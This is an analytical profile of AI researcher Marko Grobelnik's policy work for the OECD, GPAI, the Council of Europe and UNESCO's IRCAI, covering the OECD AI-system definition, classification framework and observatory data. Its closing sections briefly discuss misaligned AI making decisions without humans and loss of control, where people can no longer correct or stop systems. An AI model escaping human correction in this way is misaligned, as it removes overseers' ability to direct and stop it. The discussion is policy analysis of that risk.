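# Marko Grobelnik on AI policy: his work for the OECD and UNESCO's AI centre, and his public views

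## Grobelnik's career and the bodies he works with

Marko Grobelnik is a Slovenian researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) at the Jožef Stefan Institute, a public research institute in Ljubljana, where he co-leads the AI laboratory. Since 2018 he has also worked on AI policy, mostly as an expert representing Slovenia in international bodies. One of these is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies that sets non-binding policy standards. He helped write the definition of an AI system that the OECD adopted in 2019. His laboratory works on the data platform behind the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public website of data on AI research, investment, jobs, incidents and policies. He also co-founded the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), which operates in Ljubljana under the auspices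 of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

Nearly all of this work is advisory, so his influence depends on what each body could do with its experts' advice and on when he held each post. His published biographies are vague about those dates.

### Research and the Digital Champion post

Grobelnik works mainly in machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules, and text mining, which applies similar methods to large bodies of text. According to *Curriculum Vitae*, on the website of the Italian research foundation FBK, he joined the institute in April 1996 after sixteen months in the computer science department of the University of Ljubljana. He manages a research group of 50 people at the institute. SICRIS's *Marko Grobelnik*, his entry in the Slovenian research register, lists the post as 50%, starting in March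 1997, at the grade of junior expert or technical associate.

He has published a good deal for someone in that grade. The online bibliography *Marko Grobelnik* lists at least 144 papers from 1991 to 2025, and in April 2026 SICRIS listed 1,612 Scopus citations to his work. His projects in the register range from an employment information system on the early internet (1997 to 1999) to language resources for Slovene and a crisis-management simulator. The policy projects came late, with a Slovenian AI observatory led by his colleague Dunja Mladenić (2021 to 2023) and a framework for public trust in AI systems (2022 to 2024).

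His recent papers study how news spreads and which barriers stop it. During the pandemic, he said in *The COVID-19 pandemic has created a new reality*, on the Slovenian government's website GOV.SI, that one of the institute's projects analysed news, and that half-true or misleading stories were more of a problem than outright fakes.

In September 2016 Slovenia named him its Digital Champion for four years. Other European countries had similar posts, and the champions met occasionally to exchange knowledge. In the Slovenian Press Agency's *New digital champion sees technology as opportunity to improve lives*, he said the job centred on e-participation (citizens taking part in public affairs online) but also involved European policy and raising public awareness. He called digital technology "merely a tool making our lives easier" and planned to stress its positive side. Four years later, in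 Kongres Magazine's *Artificial intelligence is first and foremost a big opportunity for Slovenia*, he described the role as speaking up for the profession where people wanted an extra, unbiased opinion. In practice it mostly brought him invitations to give talks and interviews, by then mainly about AI and COVID-19.

So this was a post for an advocate, with no decision-making power. The term should have ended in September 2020, but the OECD's *Marko Grobelnik*, a speaker biography from 2024, still listed him as "Digital Champion".

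### The OECD, GPAI and the Council of Europe

His most consequential post came in 2018, when the OECD set up an expert group, known as AIGO, to work out what international AI principles should contain. The OECD lists 55 members, most of them from governments and the rest from companies such as IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind, trade unions, privacy organisations and universities. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired the group. It had two subgroups, one on the life cycle of AI systems and one called "What is AI". Grobelnik co-moderated the second with Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner of Mexico's telecommunications regulator.

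AIGO could not adopt anything itself. It finished in February 2019, and in May the OECD countries adopted the OECD AI Principles, a set of non-binding standards for trustworthy AI that includes a definition of an AI system. According to the OECD, G20 leaders endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. The subgroup mattered more than its name suggests because a non-binding text works only if governments choose to copy it, and a definition is the easiest part to copy. The definition was not Grobelnik's alone, since he co-chaired the subgroup and eight outside experts contributed to the two subgroups in addition to the members.

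In March 2022 the OECD gave the same abbreviation to a new official body, the Working Party on AI Governance, whose members represent their governments. Grobelnik's role as a moderator was in the earlier group and ended when that group finished its work in 2019.

In 2020, together with the observatory, the OECD launched the Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), a standing successor group of outside advisers. It advises the OECD and contributes to its work through expert groups on subjects such as risk, health, computing power and AI's possible futures, but has no vote on what the OECD adopts. Grobelnik represented Slovenia in the network by September 2020. The sessions collected in the OECD's *Marko Grobelnik's publications* give some idea of his role there. They cover a framework for classifying AI systems and live data on AI jobs and skills.

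The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative, also dates from 2020. It launched that June and was housed at the OECD from the start. In July 2024 GPAI and the OECD combined their AI work under the GPAI name, with 44 member countries. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46. GPAI's stated purpose is to help put the OECD's principles into practice, so it too depends on persuasion. Grobelnik's biographies list him as Slovenia's representative from the first months but don't describe any specific work he did there.

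The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, created CAHAI to do the first work towards a treaty on AI and human rights. A successor committee, CAI, then drafted the treaty. Neither committee could make binding rules, but a treaty, unlike the OECD's principles, binds the states that ratify it. Grobelnik represented Slovenia in CAHAI by 2020. His laboratory's biography, the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Marko Grobelnik*, gives the role as "CAHAI/CAI", so he apparently stayed on for the drafting stage. It also names him as Slovenia's representative on NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, but gives no dates for either role.

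Grobelnik's roles at AIGO and CAHAI have ended because both bodies have finished their work. The evidence conflicts on whether he still represents Slovenia in the OECD network and GPAI. The laboratory's undated biography and the OECD's 2024 biography both describe him in the present tense as Slovenia's representative. But the OECD had used almost the same text on a speaker page in 2022, so it may not have rechecked each role in 2024. The OECD's page *Martin Marzidovsek* lists Martin Marzidovšek, also a researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute, as Slovenia's representative at GPAI and the OECD. Marzidovšek advises Slovenia's digital ministry, sits in the OECD's expert group on AI futures and is the country's deputy high-level representative on the EU's AI Board.

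Marzidovšek probably now speaks for Slovenia in these bodies, and Grobelnik's years as its representative are probably wholly or mostly over. Marzidovšek's listing does not prove that Grobelnik has left, however, since a country can have more than one expert (Japan and Russia each had two in AIGO).

### IRCAI

The idea for IRCAI grew out of a congress on open educational resources that Slovenia hosted in September 2017. Slovenia's education ministry adopted the proposal in May 2018, according to the Slovenian delegation's note for EU ministers, *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence under the auspices of UNESCO* (Council of the European Union, 2019). UNESCO's leadership responded favourably that November and asked for more detail. A technical mission visited in January 2019 to assess the plan's feasibility, and UNESCO's Executive Board then recommended approval, according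 to a UNESCO conference paper (2019). The General Conference, in which all member states sit, approved it unanimously in November 2019.

The remaining formal steps took almost a year. Slovenia's education minister, Jernej Pikalo, and UNESCO's Moez Chakchouk signed the agreement in Paris on 5 March 2020. Chakchouk had been an invited expert in AIGO, and IRCAI's director, John Shawe-Taylor, had contributed to AIGO's subgroups, so the groups behind the centre and the OECD's principles overlapped from the start. The Slovenian parliament ratified the agreement in July, and it came into force on 1 October 2020. More than 1,000 people from over 50 countries registered for the official opening in March 2021, according to GOV.SI's *The launch event of IRCAI* (2021).

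Slovenia formed IRCAI from the Centre for Knowledge Transfer in Information Technologies, an existing unit at the Jožef Stefan Institute.

People often shorten "under the auspices of UNESCO" to "UNESCO's AI centre", and the OECD's biography of Grobelnik does something similar. Legally that is misleading. IRCAI is what UNESCO calls a category 2 centre, which means that it is associated with UNESCO without being part of it. The terms are in the agreement itself, whose English text Slovenia's official gazette printed in Uradni list's *Zakon o ratifikaciji Sporazuma med Vlado Republike Slovenije in Organizacijo Združenih narodov* (2020):

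- IRCAI is independent of UNESCO, and UNESCO bears no legal or financial responsibility for what it does.
- The Slovenian government provides the premises, the administrative staff and all the resources needed to run the centre, with the money passing through the Jožef Stefan Institute.
- UNESCO may lend experts or staff, but it has no duty to pay for anything.
- The centre may use UNESCO's name and logo.
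- UNESCO has a seat on the governing board, beside the Slovenian government, the institute, Slovenian universities and up to three other member states. The board approves the centre's programme and yearly work plan.
- UNESCO may evaluate the centre at any time, and either side can end the agreement at 30 days' notice.

UNESCO mainly gives the centre its name, and its control over the centre comes from being able to withdraw that name. The centre's UNESCO status was first granted for six years. In May 2026, after an evaluation, IRCAI (2026) reported that this status had been extended for another eight years, which would take it into 2034.

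IRCAI's funding is less clear. Despite the broad clause about resources, IRCAI (2020) described itself as only partly funded directly by Slovenia. Before the launch, a government spokesman told Science|Business, in *Slovenia to establish international AI research centre with UNESCO backing* (2019), that the centre would keep an existing budget of around €500,000 a year from national and EU funds, and that researchers could apply for more elsewhere. They have since done so, and the headlines in IRCAI's *News* include 9 million in EU funding for RAIDO, a project on trustworthy and energy-saving AI. They also include a fellowship for climate start-ups, run with Amazon's cloud company, AWS, which offers up to $2 million in computing credits in its 2026 round.

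Shawe-Taylor, a computer scientist at University College London, directs the centre, and Mitja Jermol is his deputy. IRCAI's *Team* lists Grobelnik and Mladenić under "Research and Strategy". In May 2020 the centre's press release *International Research Centre for AI Under the Auspices of UNESCO Appoints Artificial Intelligence Expert* (2020) quoted Grobelnik as a member of its management. At the anniversary in May 2026, other colleagues presented the main branches of the centre's work, and the programme, IRCAI's *UNESCO Chair celebration and launch* (2026), does not list him as a speaker.

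His biographies call him a co-founder of the centre, which is fair if the word means one of the people who helped start it. The Slovenian government, which is legally the founder, says only that he took part in setting it up.

IRCAI's clearest influence on policy came early, through its work on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. In July 2020 it ran an online consultation on the planned Recommendation with 74 experts from 25 countries, and UNESCO then asked it to analyse the results of all the regional consultations. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. IRCAI's *AI and Ethics* describes the centre's part as hosting, reporting and synthesising, which is a smaller role than writing the text.

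Since then it has mostly built networks and run programmes. It picks a yearly list of 100 AI projects that serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, publishes a journal on the same theme, connects research centres through a network called NAIXUS and helps organise an AI olympiad for young people. It also hosts a UNESCO chair in the ethics of AI and education jointly with Seoul National University. In autumn 2026 it responded to the international argument over AI safety with a research agenda for AI that is "ethical by design", meaning that developers build in ethical principles from the start.

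In 2024, IRCAI and UNESCO announced a study of gender bias in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in *New Report Highlights Urgent Need for Addressing Gender Bias in AI Systems*. The study, *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* by van Niekerk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, has 19 authors, including Shawe-Taylor and Mladenić but not Grobelnik. The centre's output is therefore poor evidence of his own opinions.

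### His interests

Grobelnik is also chief executive of Quintelligence, which takes on complex AI tasks for commercial clients, and has co-founded several start-ups. His biographies mention collaborations with Bloomberg, British Telecom, Microsoft Research and the *New York Times*, and more than 100 EU-funded research projects.

Grobelnik helped to decide what the OECD counts as an AI system while running a business that sells AI, and rules built on that definition could one day apply to such a business. He has also advised the OECD while his laboratory was, in the words of the OECD's biography, the "core technical partner" of its observatory, so the laboratory gains when the OECD wants more data on AI.

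Neither fact shows that his advice was slanted. AIGO deliberately included companies alongside trade unions and privacy campaigners, and the OECD's biography of him mentions both the company and the laboratory's partnership.

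## Defining, classifying and tracking AI for the OECD

Grobelnik's work for the OECD assumes that governments can't regulate AI well until they agree on what it is and have current figures on where it is going. The OECD argues in *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained* that a law on AI needs a definition as its foundation, and that governments' rules can work together across borders if they all use the same one. Governments need current figures because AI changes faster than policymakers manage to regulate it.

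In *OECD AI Policy Framework & Some Thoughts on AI*, his slides for a talk in Oslo in January 2025, Grobelnik arranges the OECD's tools in layers. The definition of an AI system comes first, followed by the system's life cycle, the principles, the classification framework and a risk assessment framework, with the observatory beside them all. Some of the slides reuse OECD material and few contain full sentences, so they are better evidence of what he chose to present than of his reasoning.

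### How the definition works

OECD countries chose to define an "AI system" and not "AI", because a system is something a policymaker can point to, according to the OECD's *What is AI?* (2024). The choice also avoids an old problem. Grobelnik's slides quote six definitions from the research literature, and most of them compare machines with human thought, which a regulator can't easily test. The OECD's definition describes parts and what they do. His diagram of it has fifteen numbered parts, which come down to a loop. In a bank's credit-scoring system the loop runs like this:

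1. Outside the system there is an environment, which can change whether or not the system acts. In chess the system can observe all of it. Here it consists of borrowers and their finances, which no system can observe completely.
2. Sensors turn part of the environment into raw data. A sensor can be a machine, such as the software that logs loan payments, or a person who types in an application.
3. An algorithm builds a model from the data, or people write one by hand. The model can be a set of rules or a mathematical function, and people may or may not be able to interpret it.
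4. Objectives guide the building and the use of the model, and a performance measure tracks how well it meets them. The bank wants to know who will repay.
5. A second algorithm applies the model to a new applicant and produces an output, in this case a score.
6. A person or a machine acts on the output. The applicant gets the loan or doesn't, and the environment has changed.

Autonomy is the degree to which this loop runs without people. People can do both the sensing and the acting, so a bank's system still meets the definition if a clerk enters the data and signs the refusal.

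Grobelnik also uses the diagram to link policy terms to technical parts of a system. He marks transparency, robustness and accountability on it, and then the sources of what he calls perception, technical and activation bias.

### What changed in 2023

Grobelnik's slides quote the 2019 definition with a middle sentence about perceiving an environment, building a model and using it to form options. That sentence does not appear in the OECD's comparison of the adopted wordings. It probably comes from the OECD (2019) paper that presented the expert group's common understanding of an AI system.

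An OECD committee approved the new wording on 16 October 2023, the date on Grobelnik's slide, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November. The main changes, with the reasons the OECD gives, were these:

| 2019 | 2023 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Some systems acquire objectives that no developer wrote down |
| "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Input matters, whether it consists of data or rules and whether people or machines supply it |
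| No mention of content | Adds "content" to the outputs | Generative AI, which produces text, images or video, clearly falls under the definition |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing in use, and the old wording could suggest that one system's autonomy goes up and down |

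The first change matters most. A self-driving system may follow traffic rules without any representation of their purpose of protecting lives. A chatbot picks up objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. The OECD still holds that a system's objectives always trace back to a human who started its development, but accepts that the engineer may not know which objectives the training data contain.

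Adaptiveness makes AI systems harder for regulators to assess. If a system keeps learning after its release, the results of a safety check done at release may no longer hold a year later. The OECD suggests building automated tests into the adaptation process, which would only partly solve the problem.

### Where AI ends and ordinary software begins

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring system with a program that refuses anyone who earns less than €1,500 a month. The program runs on a machine, takes an input and produces a decision that affects someone's life. But it lacks the element of inference, because a programmer picked the threshold and the program only compares two numbers.

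The loan program is probably outside the OECD's definition of AI, but the OECD's text alone doesn't settle the question. The answer depends on the phrase "infers how to", which the OECD applies both to building a model from inputs and to the later step from input to output. A fixed threshold seems to fail the first test. Yet the OECD also counts hand-built rule systems as AI, and one of its examples of an implicit objective is a driving rule to stop at a red light. It concedes that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum.

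The EU and the Council of Europe do distinguish AI from simple rule-based software. A recital in the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, excludes systems running on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The Council of Europe (2024) uses nearly the same words in its explanatory report on its AI treaty, and on that reading the loan program is not AI.

It is harder to say what else the definition excludes. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) include expert systems because these draw their own conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods such as logistic regression, a statistical technique often used to build credit scores. A lender could therefore try to argue that a plain scoring formula isn't AI, even though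 the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

The law firm Fox Rothschild's *The European Commission recently issued a formula for identifying Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists more exclusions, including forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average and a chess program that assesses board positions by classical heuristics (rules of thumb). The OECD, by contrast, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of an AI system that finds good moves by reasoning about the future course of the game. The Commission and the OECD define AI in almost the same words but may still disagree about whether a chess program qualifies.

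### How closely the laws follow it

The AI Act's definition is worded very similarly to the OECD's 2023 text. The main difference is that the Act makes autonomy part of the test, whereas the OECD only notes in a separate sentence that systems vary in it. The European Commission treats some independence from human involvement as a necessary condition, while adaptiveness remains optional. The Act also keeps the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had dropped because it could be misread. The autonomy requirement probably excludes little in practice, since a system that produces its own output from manually entered data already counts as autonomous enough.

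The Council of Europe says it drew its definition from the OECD's revision because of the quality of the OECD's work and the wish for common terms across countries. It adds that the definition is only for the treaty and has no universal meaning. According to the OECD, the United States and the United Nations also use its definition.

Governments copied the definition, as the OECD had hoped, but they used the 2023 revision, whereas the subgroup that Grobelnik co-moderated worked on the 2019 version. The revision kept the basic frame of a machine-based system with objectives, whose outputs can influence an environment.

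Critics find the definition too broad or too vague. In a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Is the definition of "AI system" by the OECD too broad?*, one participant calls the debate mostly meaningless, since people have always used "artificial intelligence" loosely and no definition will change that. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that when governments adopted the OECD's wording, they also adopted its ambiguities. There are now many definitions of an AI system, but few texts define an AI *model* except in relation to a system, which is awkward for rules aimed at models.

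The OECD replies that the definition is deliberately broad, because a simple system can still do harm and a government can add criteria to narrow the definition for a particular purpose. That works for a non-binding text, but in a binding law someone has to narrow the definition. Two law firms doubt that the Commission's guidelines do this well enough. In *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an "AI system"*, Matheson finds that they don't give businesses the legal certainty they had hoped for, and in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, Reed Smith finds that they lack a practical approach. The guidelines aren't binding either, so the final decision rests with the EU's Court of Justice. This uncertainty does less damage than it might seem to, because the Act sorts systems by risk and many borderline programs would face few requirements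 even if they counted as AI.

### The classification framework

In 2022, the OECD published a framework for classifying AI systems, because a definition alone does not distinguish a spam filter from a credit-scoring system. According to the OECD (2022), Grobelnik co-chaired the expert group behind the framework with Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, and all three helped to draft it. The framework is a checklist with five headings: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output.

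Grobelnik's first worked example is again credit scoring. The user is an amateur, here a bank employee who is not an AI specialist. The applicant can't opt out, and the system affects human rights, among which the OECD's report lists non-discrimination and the right to property. The sector is finance, and the function is critical because people need access to financial services. The data come from human rules and from automated records such as loan payments, and they often identify a person. The model learns from data, with human knowledge added, and can change during operation. Its task is to forecast what people will do from their past behaviour. Its autonomy is medium, with a human "on the loop" who supervises the system without necessarily making each decision.

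A regulator could conclude from these answers that applicants who can't opt out need a way to challenge the result, and that a model that changes in use needs repeated testing. The framework also treats a system's autonomy separately from its stakes. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, gets a high rating for autonomy but has no effect on human rights.

The answers are less certain than they look, however. The OECD's report lists the autonomy of a credit-scoring system as low, while Grobelnik's slide lists it as medium. Both could be correct if they describe systems at different banks. In the OECD's test survey, which received over 850 responses, only 151 of them complete, people classified the social and economic criteria fairly consistently but often left the technical ones blank or uncertain. The economic questions also caused some trouble, with testers asking the OECD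 whether a recruitment tool at a retail company belongs under retail or administrative services (OECD, 2022).

### Does it suit general-purpose AI?

Grobelnik's second example is GPT-3, a language model that generates text, with the caveat that nearly every answer depends on the application. GPT-3 could give medical advice, filter content or help with creative writing. The slide nevertheless lists "none" under critical function and "low" under autonomy, because a person has to do something with the text. Those answers fit medical advice badly, though they fit creative writing, which the OECD's report used for its own GPT-3 example.

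The OECD (2022) showed the same slide at the framework's launch, three years before the Oslo talk. Elsewhere in his slides, Grobelnik lists large systems of AI agents whose autonomous behaviour nobody designed as a coming challenge. A language model that acts as an agent would no longer rate "low", so the example was out of date by the time he used it.

The framework therefore suits applications built on a general-purpose model much better than it suits the model itself. The OECD found this in its survey, where answers became less consistent as systems became more general. This gap matters because a developer makes many safety decisions before anyone has chosen a use. The questions about data and model still apply at that stage, but the framework doesn't cover how a company governs its systems or reduces risks.

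The OECD's later work fills part of the gap. The OECD lists a voluntary reporting framework, launched by the G7 group of large economies, under which developers of advanced AI disclose how they manage risks. It has also published a trial version of indicators of what AI systems can do. *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, also from the OECD, now gives companies guidance on risk assessment, which Grobelnik's slides label "work in progress". It covers suppliers and users of AI as well as developers. None of these replaces the 2022 checklist. They mostly concern what a company does about risk, which is probably the more useful question for a general-purpose model.

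### How the observatory follows an innovation

Grobelnik says the observatory should help people detect important innovations early and even predict "the next big thing" in AI. This assumes that the ideas that will affect people's lives in the next five to ten years have already been published. People can then follow an idea through successive kinds of records: research publications, projects, developer discussions, patents, new companies and investment, job advertisements, university courses, media reports, incidents and government responses.

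Each stage has its own data. Grobelnik gives these sources and approximate sizes:

| Stage | Source | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Microsoft Academic Graph/OpenAlex, Scopus | 200 million, plus 1 million a month |
| Publicly funded projects | EU and US research funders, among others | Over 100,000 |
| Open-source projects | GitHub | 30 million repositories |
| Informal discussion | Stack Overflow | Not given |
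| Patents | Microsoft Academic Graph | Not given |
| Companies | Orbis, Dun & Bradstreet | Not given |
| Investments | Preqin | Over 20,000 |
| Jobs | LinkedIn (workers), Adzuna (vacancies) | Not given |
| Markets | Yahoo Finance, Bloomberg | Not given |
| Education | Studyportals | 3,000 universities, English courses only |
| Public interest | Google Trends, Twitter | Not given |
| News | Event Registry | 1 million items a day |
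| Incidents | A database under construction | Over 1,000 |
| Policies | The OECD's own database | 1,000 documents |

The OECD says on one page that the policy database covers almost 70 countries, and on another that it covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations.

Grobelnik's main example is TensorFlow, Google's software library for machine learning. Its sequence starts with media coverage, followed by projects, academic papers, patents and finally jobs. In the general account, research comes first and the media near the end. The order is probably different for TensorFlow because Google released it as a finished product under its own name, so reporters could write about it before researchers had used it. His charts for two other innovations, knowledge graphs and a type of neural network called LSTM, have no media stage.

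The order of stages thus varies with the kind of innovation, which makes forecasting harder. Grobelnik describes the stages as "triggering" and "influencing" one another, but curves that rise one after another don't show that one stage caused the next. Google's backing could have driven the projects, the papers and the jobs. All three examples were also already successes when he charted them. Showing that the method can predict anything would require knowing how many ideas with the same early pattern failed.

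The data have gaps that affect comparisons between countries. Studyportals supplies data only on courses taught in English, so a country that teaches machine learning in its own language appears to offer less AI education than it does. If one of its universities switches to English, the count rises even though no courses have been added. LinkedIn only has data on its own members, and it is more popular in some countries than in others. The policy database depends partly on governments to report and update their own initiatives. These sources are probably good enough to show a trend within one country over a few years, but ranking countries by AI skills or courses requires much more caution.

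### The principles, and a claim about them

The OECD AI Principles themselves call for this kind of measurement, asking governments to develop internationally comparable indicators of AI. That request is in the second half of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which gives governments five recommendations, on research, infrastructure and data, regulation, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. The first half contains five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI:

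- AI should contribute to inclusive growth, well-being and sustainability.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- People should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to challenge a result that harms them.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe.
- Those who build and run them should be accountable.

The principles are a political commitment, and the OECD expects governments that sign up to do their best to carry them out.

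In May 2024 the OECD revised the principles, partly because of generative AI. The new text covers misinformation and deliberate misuse, and calls for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Grobelnik's slides from eight months later still had the 2019 text.

They also call the principles "the only politically agreed AI document so far", with 44 countries behind it. By January 2025 that was wrong. UNESCO, which has a much wider membership than the OECD, had adopted its Recommendation more than three years earlier, and the Council of Europe had adopted its treaty in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The country count was also out of date. According to an OECD summary (2022), a speaker at the 2021 ministerial meeting had already put it at 46.

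The slide is probably left over from 2019 or 2020, when the claim was much easier to defend. Grobelnik almost certainly knew about the other two texts, since IRCAI had a part in the first and he sat on the committee that did the preparatory work for the second. The narrower claim that the OECD's text was the first intergovernmental standard on AI would have been accurate.

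## His views on regulation, human rights and loss of control

In the Oslo slides, Grobelnik also draws two lessons from his years of policymaking at the OECD. He argues that legal and technical people use concepts that don't map onto each other, and that technology changes faster than policymakers manage to regulate it. The slides then list properties of AI that could endanger human rights. In its strongest form, his case is that people defend their rights by finding out why a decision went against them, getting someone to step in, and holding someone responsible, and that AI makes each of these harder. On this view, the rules that should make up for it come late and in words that engineers can't test.

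He has not published that argument as a single text. It is spread across slides, a few press quotes, and short English summaries by his laboratory. At least one of those summaries leaves out his most striking remark.

### Fairness in law and in numbers

One slide places normative documents at the top and technical AI systems at the bottom. A gap separates them because the documents use abstract concepts, while engineers need indicators they can measure. He presents the diagram as an approach to bridging the gap, so he presumably thinks it can be done.

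Fairness, which the OECD AI Principles ask for, shows how hard that is. Suppose a bank uses one scoring system on two groups of 100 applicants, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay a loan | 80 | 50 |
| Get a loan | 80 | 20 |
| Get a loan and repay it | 72 | 18 |
| Would repay but get no loan | 8 | 32 |

The bank's engineer can call this fair because 90% of borrowers repay in both groups, so a "yes" means the same thing for everyone. A lawyer for group B can answer that the system turns away 64% of that group's reliable applicants and only 10% of group A's. Someone else may compare the approval rates, which are 80% and 20%. Better engineering won't settle this, because no useful scoring rule can make all three measures equal as long as the groups repay at different rates. Somebody has to decide which measure defines "fair" in law.

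The news organisation ProPublica claimed that COMPAS, a program that advises American judges, recommended decisions that discriminated by ethnic origin. Ivan Bratko, a pioneer of AI in Slovenia and a former head of department at the Jožef Stefan Institute, called the accusation nonsense in an interview with Kapitanovič (2023) for the newspaper Delo. He argued that algorithms find regularities in data mathematically, and that the result could at most indicate that judges had been biased in the past. He said that some researchers thought ProPublica's analysis completely wrong, and that he tended to agree, although the question had no accepted final answer.

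His concession about the judges matters more than he acknowledges. If past decisions were biased, a program can reproduce their pattern accurately and still treat a defendant unfairly. Bratko defended the program's accuracy, while ProPublica objected to its effects, which is roughly the gap Grobelnik describes.

Laws have always used words like "reasonable" and left the courts to apply them case by case. But a scoring system applies one interpretation of such a word to every applicant from its first day, and a court may not review it for years.

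### Rules that come late

Grobelnik's second lesson reappears in an article that Jožef Stefan Institute (2025) lists under December 2025. According to the laboratory's summary, he described AI as being in a "wild west" phase in which technology was outpacing legal frameworks (only "wild west" is in quotation marks, so the rest may not be his wording). This was an exaggeration for Europe, where the AI Act had been in force for more than a year. The description better fits the race between the United States and China, which the article also covered. The OECD had to revise both its definition and its principles within about five years, which supports his general point.

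Grobelnik's recorded proposals are mostly about monitoring AI more closely. This is a more modest response than the others available to governments if law is slower than technology, which are to pass laws faster, make them looser, or try to slow the technology down. Monitoring can help regulators detect problems, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop them. At the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), held at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, Grobelnik stressed real-time monitoring and the strategic risks of generative AI, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute. That is consistent with his work on the observatory.

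The same summary mentions an urgent need for international "red lines", meaning limits that AI development must not cross, but attributes this call to the conference, not to Grobelnik. He may well agree, but the summary is not evidence that he does. It also calls his role at the conference "pivotal", but that description comes from his own laboratory.

### Properties that could endanger human rights

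Grobelnik names six properties of AI systems and says that they are only some of the relevant ones:

- AI systems can work with data on the scale of everything people have put into digital form, and AI agents can call on further agents. People can't manage complexity beyond a certain point.
- The models are black boxes, in a form that suits machines and not people, who get no explanation back.
- They react faster than people do.
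- They can make decisions with humans "out of the loop". He links this danger to misalignment, a mismatch between human and machine values.
- The chain of people and organisations behind a system is long, so it is unclear who is accountable.
- The systems are imperfect, and it is hard to guarantee stable results.

An applicant the bank refuses could run into most of these at once. The clerk can't explain the score. The bank blames the software supplier, which blames the company that trained the model. A slightly different application might have got a different answer. None of this requires an AI system with aims of its own, and it would still happen if AI stopped improving.

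Unlike the others, the fourth property concerns the system's goals. It also leads most directly to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. Scale and speed make loss of control worse, because a person can overrule a machine's decision only if there is time to notice it and there are few enough decisions to check.

The slide doesn't rank the properties or match them to particular rights, which makes it less useful to a legislator. It also doesn't compare AI systems with human decision-makers. Loan officers can be inconsistent and may not know their own reasons, and a regulator can run a thousand test applications through a model far more easily than through a loan officer. Opacity is therefore a stronger argument for testing AI systems than for preferring people.

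### Models that people can't read

A further slide sorts AI methods by whether people can interpret the model and whether they already know the phenomenon it describes:

| | Phenomena that people know | Phenomena that people don't know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Traditional statistics, traditional AI, logical reasoning | Advanced statistics, AI that finds patterns without labelled examples, such as anomaly detection |
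| Uninterpretable model | Most AI since 2010, including deep neural networks and transformers | "AI to come", with reasoning over several steps and learning during use |

Grobelnik expects development to move towards the bottom right, where AI could reach concepts and relations that nobody has discovered, "far from what humanity knows today".

The move makes oversight harder. In the bottom-left cell, nobody understands the model, but people understand the subject and can spot a wrong answer. A radiologist, for example, can disagree with a program about a scan without knowing how the program works. In the bottom-right cell, that kind of expertise no longer helps. Grobelnik's open problems for the field also include explaining why large language models work "at all" and developing "world models" that would relate AI to a world people can understand.

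However, the table doesn't separate whether people can understand a model from whether they can check its output. If a neural network produces a mathematical proof, a separate program can verify each step, even if the theorem is new and nobody understands the network. A medical or social forecast can't be checked this way, and a decision based on it may have done harm by the time the outcome is known. Whether the bottom-right cell is dangerous therefore depends a lot on the task, which the table doesn't include.

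### Do computers get four times faster every year?

According to the slides, computer speed grows about fourfold a year, which would make computers about a thousand times faster in five years. The growth rate appears in the list of dangers and again under its own heading.

The number probably comes from Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, whom Grobelnik quotes beside it. In March 2024 Huang said that Moore's law, the long-running trend of ever denser chips, would at best have delivered a hundredfold gain in a decade, while Nvidia and others had made language-model processing "a million times faster". If the million also refers to a decade, the gain is a factor of 3.98 a year (the tenth root of a million), compared with about 1.6 a year for the hundredfold gain.

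Huang, who sells the processors, was talking only about language models, though, and he credited new algorithms and software frameworks as well as processors. A computer that runs a language model a million times faster does not run a weather simulation or a payroll a million times faster. "Computers are about four times faster every year" is therefore a fair summary of his claim about language models but wrong as a general statement.

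Machines already react faster than people, so making them even faster changes little for a human supervisor. The amount of AI activity to check is what overwhelms a supervisor, and it depends on how many systems are running as well as how fast each one is. Grobelnik's conclusion about oversight is therefore still sound, although the statistic he used to support it does not hold up.

### "Slipping out of human hands"

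On 12 September 2026, Grobelnik sat on a panel at the Draga study days in Opčine, near Trieste, where the moderator, Breda Susič, asked whether AI would be useful or dangerous to people over the next ten years. According to Sternad (2026) in *Umetna inteligenca*, he replied that people had received a magic wand with no particular ethics, which could grant any number of wishes. He said that people had taught computers until now, but computers had reached the point of improving and teaching themselves. "We are moving into a mechanism that is slipping out of human hands", he said, connecting this with systems that will carry out tasks on their own.

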